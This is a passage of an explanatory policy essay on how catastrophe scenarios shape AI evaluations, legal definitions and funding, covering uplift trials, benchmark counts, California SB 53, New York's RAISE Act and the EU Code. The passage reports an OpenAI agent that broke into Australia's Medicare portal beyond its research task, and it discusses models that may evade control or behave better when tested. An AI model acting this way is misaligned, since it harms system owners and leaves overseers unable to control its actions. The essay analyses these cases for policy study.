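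Discrimination and surveillance are happening now, but they usually show up in statistics and rarely make a dramatic story. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an algorithm used in the checks treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. To each family, it looked like a dispute with the tax authority. It became a national scandal only after years of work by parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Critics from poorer countries make a related complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to ranking extinction as the most important risk, and cites Kenya, where online misinformation did damage before chatbots arrived.

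People who defend the focus on sudden catastrophe also have good arguments. A society can usually correct a slow harm once it notices, as the Dutch eventually did, but it may get no second chance after an engineered pandemic. Courts and data protection agencies already deal with discrimination, however imperfectly, while until recently hardly anybody was responsible for preventing AI-assisted bioweapons. Some measures, such as outside testing and incident reporting, help with both kinds of harm. The first argument is the strongest, but it assumes that the people who notice a slow harm still have the power to correct it. Concentrated power and gradual disempowerment are dangerous because they may take that power away. A set of scenarios should therefore probably include at least one slow story, even though it will be less vivid than the others.

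### Checking a story before using it

Some errors in judging a story are easy to reduce. In their question about heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman cut the share of people making the conjunction error from 65% to 25% by asking how many men out of 100 fitted each description. When they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55, the share fell to 11%. Before anyone reads a story about AI agents causing a long blackout, an official could ask a panel to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many include such a blackout. After reading it, the panel could say how many of those blackouts happen the way the story describes. The answers would still be guesses, but the panel would be less likely to give the detailed story a higher number than the blackout itself.

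A different check, scenario scrutiny, tests whether a policy would work. The person proposing the policy writes out a plausible future in which it makes things better. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking at each stage what happens next and whether everyone has already done whatever best serves their own interests. If the writer can't produce a story in which the policy solves the main problem, the policy probably needs more work.

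AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass the people who made them. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to make its research 50 times faster, but can't tell whether Agent-4 shares the company's aims. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4, but if it stops, it loses its two-month lead over a Chinese rival. The group uses this moment to test a law that would make AI companies liable for harm. The law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it has little effect on OpenBrain's choice.

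The group found a gap in its own plans in the same way. While writing a new story in which the United States and China agree to pause development, it realised that neither country would be able to check whether the other had stopped. It then added an urgent programme to develop ways to check, and says this changed what it wants governments to do now. This is a better result than most scenario exercises can show, though it changed a research group's plans, not a government's.

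Critics of *AI 2027* have mostly attacked its dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal, examines the forecasting model behind the story. In one version of the model, the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, infinitely many doublings take only 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), so the assumption produces an early date almost regardless of the data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect even very capable AI to change society slowly, because organisations take years to adapt. A company could still face OpenBrain's choice even if both criticisms are right, but a country preparing for that choice would want to know whether it had one year or ten.

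Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. Its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project says anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, so it writes several. It also warns that a detailed story can make its writer too confident. A reader who commented on the method argued that governments often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be unrealistic.

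The choice of story can also decide whether a policy seems effective. Liability law works badly in *AI 2027*, where the crisis comes within months and inside one company. It might work much better in a story like the Dutch scandal, where thousands of families had losses they could prove and a public body to sue. It would probably do little against gradual disempowerment, in which nobody has clearly broken a rule. An official might therefore drop liability law after testing it only against *AI 2027*, or think it was enough after testing it only against the Dutch case.

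## How scenarios decide what AI systems are tested for

To judge whether an AI model is safe to release, staff have to turn a catastrophe scenario, such as an engineered pandemic, into an evaluation. In doing so, they replace the harm they fear with something they can measure. This is often sensible, but it affects which models get extra safeguards and which dangers nobody looks for.

### From a story to a safeguard

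For biological misuse, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Scenario: a lone attacker wants to start an epidemic and uses an AI model for help.
2. Threat model: analysts list what the attacker would have to do, in order, from choosing a method to carrying out the attack.
3. Critical step: they look for the point at which AI would help most.
4. Proxy: they find something measurable to stand in for that help, such as answers to hard laboratory questions.
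5. Capability threshold: they decide how high a score is too high.
6. Safeguard: a model that reaches the threshold gets filters, restricted access or better protection against theft.

Companies test a model's knowledge because they can examine it before anything goes wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls a model with such knowledge the hazard, the release of a harmful agent the event, and the deaths and injuries the consequence. The same knowledge is useful in medicine, so a high score shows only that a model could help an attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and help troubleshooting failed experiments. They still have to do the physical work themselves.

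Amazon has published an unusually complete example of the process, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It describes a test of an unreleased model against four scenarios, one for each type of CBRN weapon. In three of them, a lone attacker had $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. The researchers recruited people with a little scientific training, gave them a page about the attacker's life and motives, and asked them to write a plan. One group had only a search engine, another had the model, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and improved it with the model on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which writers had used AI.

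Amazon counted the uplift as "material" only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale and the difference was statistically significant. These conditions had to hold for both new and improved plans. The study reported 527 participants, although the group sizes in the results add up to 531. Only the radiological scenario met the conditions. Amazon then added training and filters to address this, and the model stayed below the threshold when retested.

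The result depended heavily on the proxy used. The specialists also rated how expert the model's instructions were, and on that measure the model exceeded Amazon's threshold in all four scenarios. In biology, they rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level, above the 10% threshold, even though the model gave no material uplift there.

The scenario's influence on the test is also easy to trace. In the nuclear case, the attacker was a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain material and take it across a border. The scenario ends before anyone uses a weapon, so the specialists had no casualties to estimate and the nuclear results include no casualty score. Gupta and colleagues wrote the scenario first and built the scoring around it, which is better evidence of cause than exists for most policies in this field.

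### What the uplift trials found

In an early trial at RAND, 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using an AI model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. RAND said that the models of the time, which dated from the summer of 2023, "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh (2024) objected a few weeks later that studies with such limits were better treated as a guide to further research than as conclusive. With so few teams, the trial was likely to detect only a very large difference.

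By 2025 AI models were doing extremely well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. People with little biology training could use this knowledge too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems on paper and on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

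Laboratory work gave a much less dramatic result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave them five tasks that together model making a virus. The novices were trained only in safety and how to use AI. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

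AI may still have made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI reduced the chance of success) to 2.62. Although wide, this range suggests that the fourfold gain on written problems did not carry over to the laboratory.

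*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to trace some of the failures to wrong choices of materials and method. Many people instead blame a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up only by doing the work. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%.

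Some failures that looked like clumsiness began with bad advice from a model. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer give some of that bad advice, and a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Officials therefore had less reason to be reassured by the 5.2% figure in November 2026 than in February.

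Trials of newer models have gone back to written plans. *Section 2*, a web version of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores in a virology trial ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the group with the most AI help. Participants using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their plans, down from 6.6 with an earlier model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. No group worked with the internet alone. The result was not statistically significant, and Beam's developer used it as one input to its decision about releasing the model. Comparing Beam with a rival makes sense for a single release, because an attacker who can already use Kimi K3 gains little from an equally capable model. But if every company compares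 its model with the latest rival, small gains can add up unnoticed. OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem.

These figures aren't directly comparable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing uplift across written, computer and laboratory studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for such studies because the word doesn't specify the design or what the researchers measured. A legislator who hears that AI makes people "four times better" at biology should ask who the people were, what they did and what resources the comparison group had.

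Most of the trials recruited novices, which suits a scenario about a lone amateur. A trained group with its own laboratory would probably gain less from AI in relative terms, but it could do more harm with a small gain. Planners who start from a scenario about such a group would need to test experts, who are harder to recruit and cost more.

### Acting on an unclear result

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The evidence included a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues list its result as an uplift of 2.53 times. Zhang and colleagues describe such trials as a factor in the decision, but they also complain that earlier uplift studies were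 extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

Other companies, and Anthropic in later decisions, have followed the same reasoning. In August 2026 OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber. It planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills at first. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not as having crossed the threshold for novel ones. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thinks that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

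Under Amazon's rule, a model crosses the threshold only when a trial demonstrates uplift, so a trial too small to detect uplift would let a dangerous model through. In practice, Amazon also added protections when results came close to the threshold. Under Anthropic's approach, a small trial leads to more caution because it can't rule much out. The Active Site trial's results would not have crossed a threshold like Amazon's, but they could have triggered precautions under a rule like Anthropic's, since they left open the possibility that AI more than doubled a novice's chances of success.

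The precautionary rule is safer while safeguards have few drawbacks. But filters block some biologists' legitimate questions, and the rule may stop being informative. As models improve, companies will be unable to rule out serious help from almost any leading model, so every release will trigger the safeguards whatever the trial's result. It will then be more useful to test whether the safeguards work. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

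### Counting the tests

Public benchmarks are sets of questions that anyone can put to a model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six of them by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The model's labels had agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. They then grouped the results under the code's four systemic risks. The last column below comes from their more detailed counts.

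| EU systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The sums are correct, but the 88.2% is misleading. Almost all of it comes from questions about factual errors (104,640) and discriminatory bias (56,249), which Prandi and colleagues treat as components of manipulation, even though a model that gets a history question wrong is not manipulating anyone. They also add the categories together, so a question with two labels can count twice. By the stricter measure, manipulation still gets more questions than the other three dangers, but only about 0.3% of the total.

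The total also looks inflated. The study counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam that has about 15,900. Adding the 99,842 practice questions that MMLU's makers supplied for training models gives the study's figure. If that is the explanation, more than half of the questions in the study are not test questions. Removing them would change the percentages substantially but not the main finding, because 17 questions about CBRN weapons would still be very few out of the remaining 95,000.

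Prandi and colleagues' choice of benchmarks matters more. They left tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, out of their six benchmarks, although their own survey of what companies use found that OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on them. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. Their study therefore does not show that nobody tests for catastrophe, but it does show that general exams are poor evidence of safety, which is useful to know because companies advertise those scores.

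The system cards that companies publish with new models give nearly the opposite impression. In a card from July 2026, Anthropic puts its tests for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomy directly after the introduction. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports on many hacking tests, and Anthropic names four on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms another of its models. OpenAI (2026) puts Astra's Critical rating for cyber at the top of its card. The cards still cover everyday harms. OpenAI, for example, describes how Astra handles requests for help with fraud or a violent attack, and how it treats users under 18.

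The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models from many companies, covers a wider range of risks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and the strength of safeguards, as well as political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The institute, a public body with no product to sell, kept testing for persuasion after OpenAI removed it from its own list of dangers eight months before the report. The institute also influences tests it doesn't run through its free evaluation software, Inspect, which Zhang and colleagues used to score models.

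The number of test questions is a poor measure of effort. A company can run thousands of multiple-choice questions about bias through a model in an afternoon, whereas Active Site needed a laboratory and eight weeks to answer one question about biology. Spending on tests for each type of harm would be a better measure of companies' and institutes' priorities, but nobody appears to have published a comparison.

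### What to measure for loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest of the main scenarios to test for, partly because it may involve no attacker. Of the 844 questions in the table, 813 concern misalignment. Most of these come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theory, but a model can answer them correctly and still pursue goals that nobody gave it.

Testers can measure what a model is able to do or what it tends to do. Ability is easier to measure. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of Anthropic's own engineers at AI research, which is reassuring only while it remains true. Tendencies are harder to measure because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Unplanned incidents can therefore reveal more about tendencies than planned tests. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of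 catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after reports of how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to measure hacking.

### Do measurable dangers push out the others?

Critics argue that this system reinforces itself, because a danger without a test triggers no safeguard and produces no data that might persuade anyone to build a test. Chin studied six catastrophic risks and found that companies typically test for three: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. They don't usually test for gradual loss of control, environmental damage or geopolitical conflict, although many people now regard these as credible threats too.

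Defenders of current testing reply that it has to start with the harms for which tests exist. A bad test could be worse than none, because a company would cite a good score as proof of safety. Some harms, such as slow dependence on AI, also don't appear until after release, so earlier tests can't find them.

The lack of a test method is a good explanation for why a company would leave out slow dependence, but it can't fully explain leaving out persuasion. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have already run controlled trials of AI and political persuasion, and the British institute tests for it.

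There is little evidence that testing for one danger takes resources away from testing for another. Bias tests are cheap and mostly automatic, while uplift trials need virologists and laboratories, so cancelling bias tests would free little money for uplift trials. People who think catastrophe gets too much attention tend to look at safety frameworks, whereas Prandi and colleagues look at public benchmarks and complain that questions about factual errors and bias crowd out tests of dangerous abilities. Neither side has shown that dropping a test for one harm would have led to a test for another.

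Ease of measurement more clearly affects which parts of a single danger are tested. Testers have studied novices more than trained groups, and written plans more than laboratory work. Companies could correct for this with little effort by publishing the full threat model beside each result and marking the steps they did not test. Hong and colleagues did something similar for the Active Site trial. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even if every novice had succeeded, it would not have shown that any of them could make a virus alone.

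## How scenarios become legal definitions

A law about AI catastrophe has to specify how many people must be hurt, how the harm must be caused, and whether it must come from one event or can add up over several. California and the European Union answered these questions in 2025, and New York answered them twice between December 2025 and March 2026. Their answers determine which dangers companies must assess and which incidents they must report.

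### A lower threshold for biology

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained an early example of a legal definition shaped by a scenario. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. Computing power is a rough measure of general ability, so the higher threshold could miss a specialised model that might help someone design a pathogen without being good at anything else. The order set no separate threshold for models trained mainly on computer code or chemistry, so the lower threshold was very probably a response to the pandemic scenario.

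The lower threshold covered a model that the general one would have missed. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left little time to learn whether reporting made such models safer.

The order also gave three examples of what a dangerous model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. All three appear in the state and European texts that followed.

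### California requires a single incident

In *California SB 53* (2025), the State of California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. This means that more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or that the cost of damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

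- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a risk must meet conditions on both size and route, but summaries can obscure this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the casualties and the routes in one list joined by "or", so a reader could think the law covers any model able to evade control. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* mentions deaths but not injuries, although an attack that killed five people and seriously injured 50 would meet the size condition.

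SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the largest developers must cover in their published safety frameworks, and it helps determine which incidents developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't make a company liable for a catastrophe. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies have to comply.

The legislature's findings name "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", which closely match the three routes. This is good evidence that the headline scenarios shaped the list. Political bargaining then decided much of the detail. The July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. It covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and any model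 able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September, legislators had broadened the bill by halving the threshold, but they had also narrowed it by deleting "scheme, or course of conduct". They also limited the cyberattack route to AI acting without oversight, so the final definition excludes a criminal's use of AI as an assistant in a cyberattack.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in its September analysis that legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' objections. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Legislators had reason to compromise because Governor Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before.

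### New York signs one definition and adopts another

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The text she signed, State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), is built around "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm must come from a CBRN weapon or from an AI system that, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. These routes match the dangers one of the bill's sponsors had stressed, automated crime and bioweapons, in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*.

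This first version didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, but it limited developers' responsibility for harm caused by a human attacker. A developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A company with hundreds of millions of users could argue that a terrorist attack by one of them was foreseeable but not a probable consequence of its activities.

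Hochul signed this text on the understanding that legislators would change it. She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

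The amendment removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York did keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's 15 days.

New York's legislators also copied California's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but left out the words naming hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The statute keeps the three routes without the scenarios that explain them. Because New York copied the text, the match with California is weak evidence that its legislators separately judged these to be the right dangers. The December text is a better guide to what they would have chosen alone, and it had no separate route for a model that evades control.

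### How Europe got from six dangers to four

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four of these under the chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A risk doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths to count. Manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

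The first draft, from November 2024, listed six dangers: versions of the final four, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The final text no longer lists automated research separately, and instead treats AI that creates or improves other AI as one way people could lose control.

The argument over discrimination was more heated. In March 2025 the third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could choose to consider. The best legal argument for the move was that the AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities, a limit that the experts who chaired the drafting call the core of the Act's definition. Discrimination fits that definition poorly because simple software can also discriminate, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed. People who wanted a short list also feared that a broad one would burden developers of low-risk models.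 The drafters were also shortening the Code as a whole. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. The Act's text gave them a reasonable case, because recital 110, which the Code cites as a basis for its list, mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

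The final text is a compromise under which companies must consider discrimination, which they can no longer ignore, but may conclude that it isn't a systemic risk. Besides the four risks the text specifies, a company must list other possible systemic risks, using examples that include discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to economic security and democratic processes. It then decides which of these its model poses. The company must define measurable levels of danger for the four specified risks, based on what the model can do, but may use different criteria for the others if such levels don't suit them.

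The Code also requires companies to develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify and use them to work out how the harm might happen. Companies choose how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided that both the number and the detail are "appropriate". A company could therefore comply by writing one convenient scenario for each risk, unless the EU's AI Office objects.

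### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. It assumes that the AI model is powerful enough for each text to apply, and that no survivors are seriously injured in the first two cases.

| Case | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first signed | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with expert-level AI help, 60 deaths | Covered | Not covered (under 100 people) | Covered |
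| The same 60 deaths spread over 20 attacks | Probably not covered | Not covered (under 100 people) | Covered |
| Cyberattack causing $2 billion in damage | Covered only if AI acted without meaningful oversight | Covered only if AI acted without meaningful intervention | Covered |
| OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal | Apparently not reportable | Arguably reportable | Arguably reportable |
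| Slow mass job loss | Not covered | Not covered | Company decides |

In the first case, the kind of weapon matters as much as the number of deaths. If the attackers had used AI to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, neither state's law would cover it, because the weapons provision covers only CBRN weapons and the crime provision requires the AI to act on its own. SB 53 also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without AI. The developer could argue that each fact its model supplied was in some textbook, and the state would have to argue that the model helped by choosing and combining those facts.

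The second case depends on the meaning of "single incident", which SB 53 doesn't define. A prosecutor might call 20 attacks by one group a single incident, but a court would probably notice that legislators had removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered such a series if enough people had died. The single-incident rule also excludes accumulative harm almost by definition. New York's first version might have counted the attacks together if they had hurt 100 people. Under the EU Code, a company would have to report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, and could combine similar incidents in one report.

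The cyberattack may not meet the damage threshold in either state law, because both exclude falls in share value. If lost share value made up $1.2 billion of the $2 billion, only $800 million would count, which is below the threshold even if AI agents carried out the whole attack themselves. The European text covers large, sophisticated attacks whether AI carries them out or helps a human attacker.

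The Medicare breach happened on 19 June 2026, while an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency in charge until 10 September, 29 days later. It reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

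SB 53 was already in force and OpenAI is based in California, but the breach doesn't seem to be a "critical safety incident" under the law. Most of the categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining one requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, and nothing in the published account suggests this agent did so. OpenAI might still have to mention the breach in the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that it sends to the state. Although California's legislators had listed loss of control among their main fears, the law gave them no right to a prompt report when an agent went well beyond its task.

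New York's first version might have worked better. It covered an AI system acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of a company's controls, if the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The company would have had to report the event within 72 hours of learning of it. The EU Code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, though OpenAI could argue that a breach of a portal with no sensitive data isn't serious.

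Another weakness of reporting rules that depend on actual harm is that companies and victims often don't know at first what harm was done. As late as 24 September, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an urgent review and said that lessons from the breach would inform the government's AI standards legislation. The government was already developing that legislation, but the breach may well affect its contents. Drafters could test any proposed definition of an AI incident by checking whether it includes this breach.

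Slow job loss meets almost none of the conditions in the state laws. It doesn't come from a single incident or follow any of the listed routes to harm, and it probably doesn't count as loss of property, since future wages are not usually property. In Europe, a company has to consider economic security, but it could conclude that job losses are not specific to the most advanced models.

### What the government would have to prove

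Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation with little proof of danger. The state has to show that a large developer failed to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that it made a misleading statement. Under the first version of New York's bill, the state could also have tried to prove that releasing a model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the state more power, but its case would have been much harder to argue, with experts disagreeing about a disaster that had not happened.

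In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced AI systems. A company that released such a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and the government would have to prove only the release of a covered system and the failure to comply. The bill's list of harmful incidents is much broader than California's and includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and damage to "healthy labor markets". It is the only one of these texts that names something close to mass job loss.

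The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in the same month, has no list of catastrophes. It would treat AI systems as products and let the US attorney general, states and individuals sue over harm from defective ones. Whoever sued would have to show that a fault in the product had already harmed someone, which suits cases with identifiable victims better than it suits preventing a pandemic. Under a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Congress was considering by September 2026, prosecutors would instead face the problem of showing that a system was superintelligent, though they would not need to show that it was dangerous.

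Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

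The laboratory evidence on AI help with biology is still inconclusive, so the government would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was likely, let alone imminent. Anthropic uses a lower standard for itself, adding safeguards when it cannot rule out serious help with weapons. Some difference is reasonable, because a court order blocking a product is more drastic than a company's choice to add filters. But requiring proof that a catastrophe is imminent would probably prevent the government from acting until very late.

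### Are narrow lists a mistake?

With a narrow list, a company can tell before releasing a model which dangers it has to assess, and an official can check whether it did. If a law covered every serious effect of AI on society, companies would probably respond with long, vague documents that nobody could enforce. A bill with a short list is also easier to pass. California's more demanding 2024 bill failed, while SB 53 became law after legislators narrowed it.

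Critics can point to the gaps in the table, but defenders could reply that other laws deal with many of those cases, since hacking and murder are already crimes and governments have employment policies. This is a good answer for the attack with ordinary explosives, where police know what to do. It is less convincing for the Medicare breach, because Australian officials could not investigate until OpenAI told them, and existing law had not made the company do so quickly.

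A list can also become fixed before anyone knows whether it is right. New York adopted California's definition within six months of its enactment, and companies have begun to write their frameworks around the legal categories. They are likely to build tests for the same dangers, which will make those dangers the easiest to regulate next time. Each step is sensible, but the growing agreement can be mistaken for evidence that the original list was right.

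California's provision for updating SB 53 does little to prevent this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the disasters the law covers. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. The chairs of the European drafting group wanted a review of the safety chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

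Legislators could avoid much of the conflict by using different lists for different purposes. A government that wants to block a model or impose a heavy fine needs a narrow definition, because the company must be able to know what is forbidden. The definition for incident reporting should be much wider, because reports burden companies much less and are meant to reveal dangers that nobody has listed yet. California's legislators instead narrowed the reporting definition while drafting SB 53. The July version would have required developers to report the theft of a model's internal parameters whether or not anyone was hurt. Under the final law, a developer has to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury or falls under one of the other categories.

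## How scenarios move money

Officials usually cite a danger when they ask for money, but governments rarely have a rule that ties the spending to that danger. One exception is a large US biodefence fund that can pay only for protection against threats officials have formally named, so researchers can check what naming a threat achieves. Funding for AI safety is newer and has no comparable rule.

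### The finding that allows a purchase

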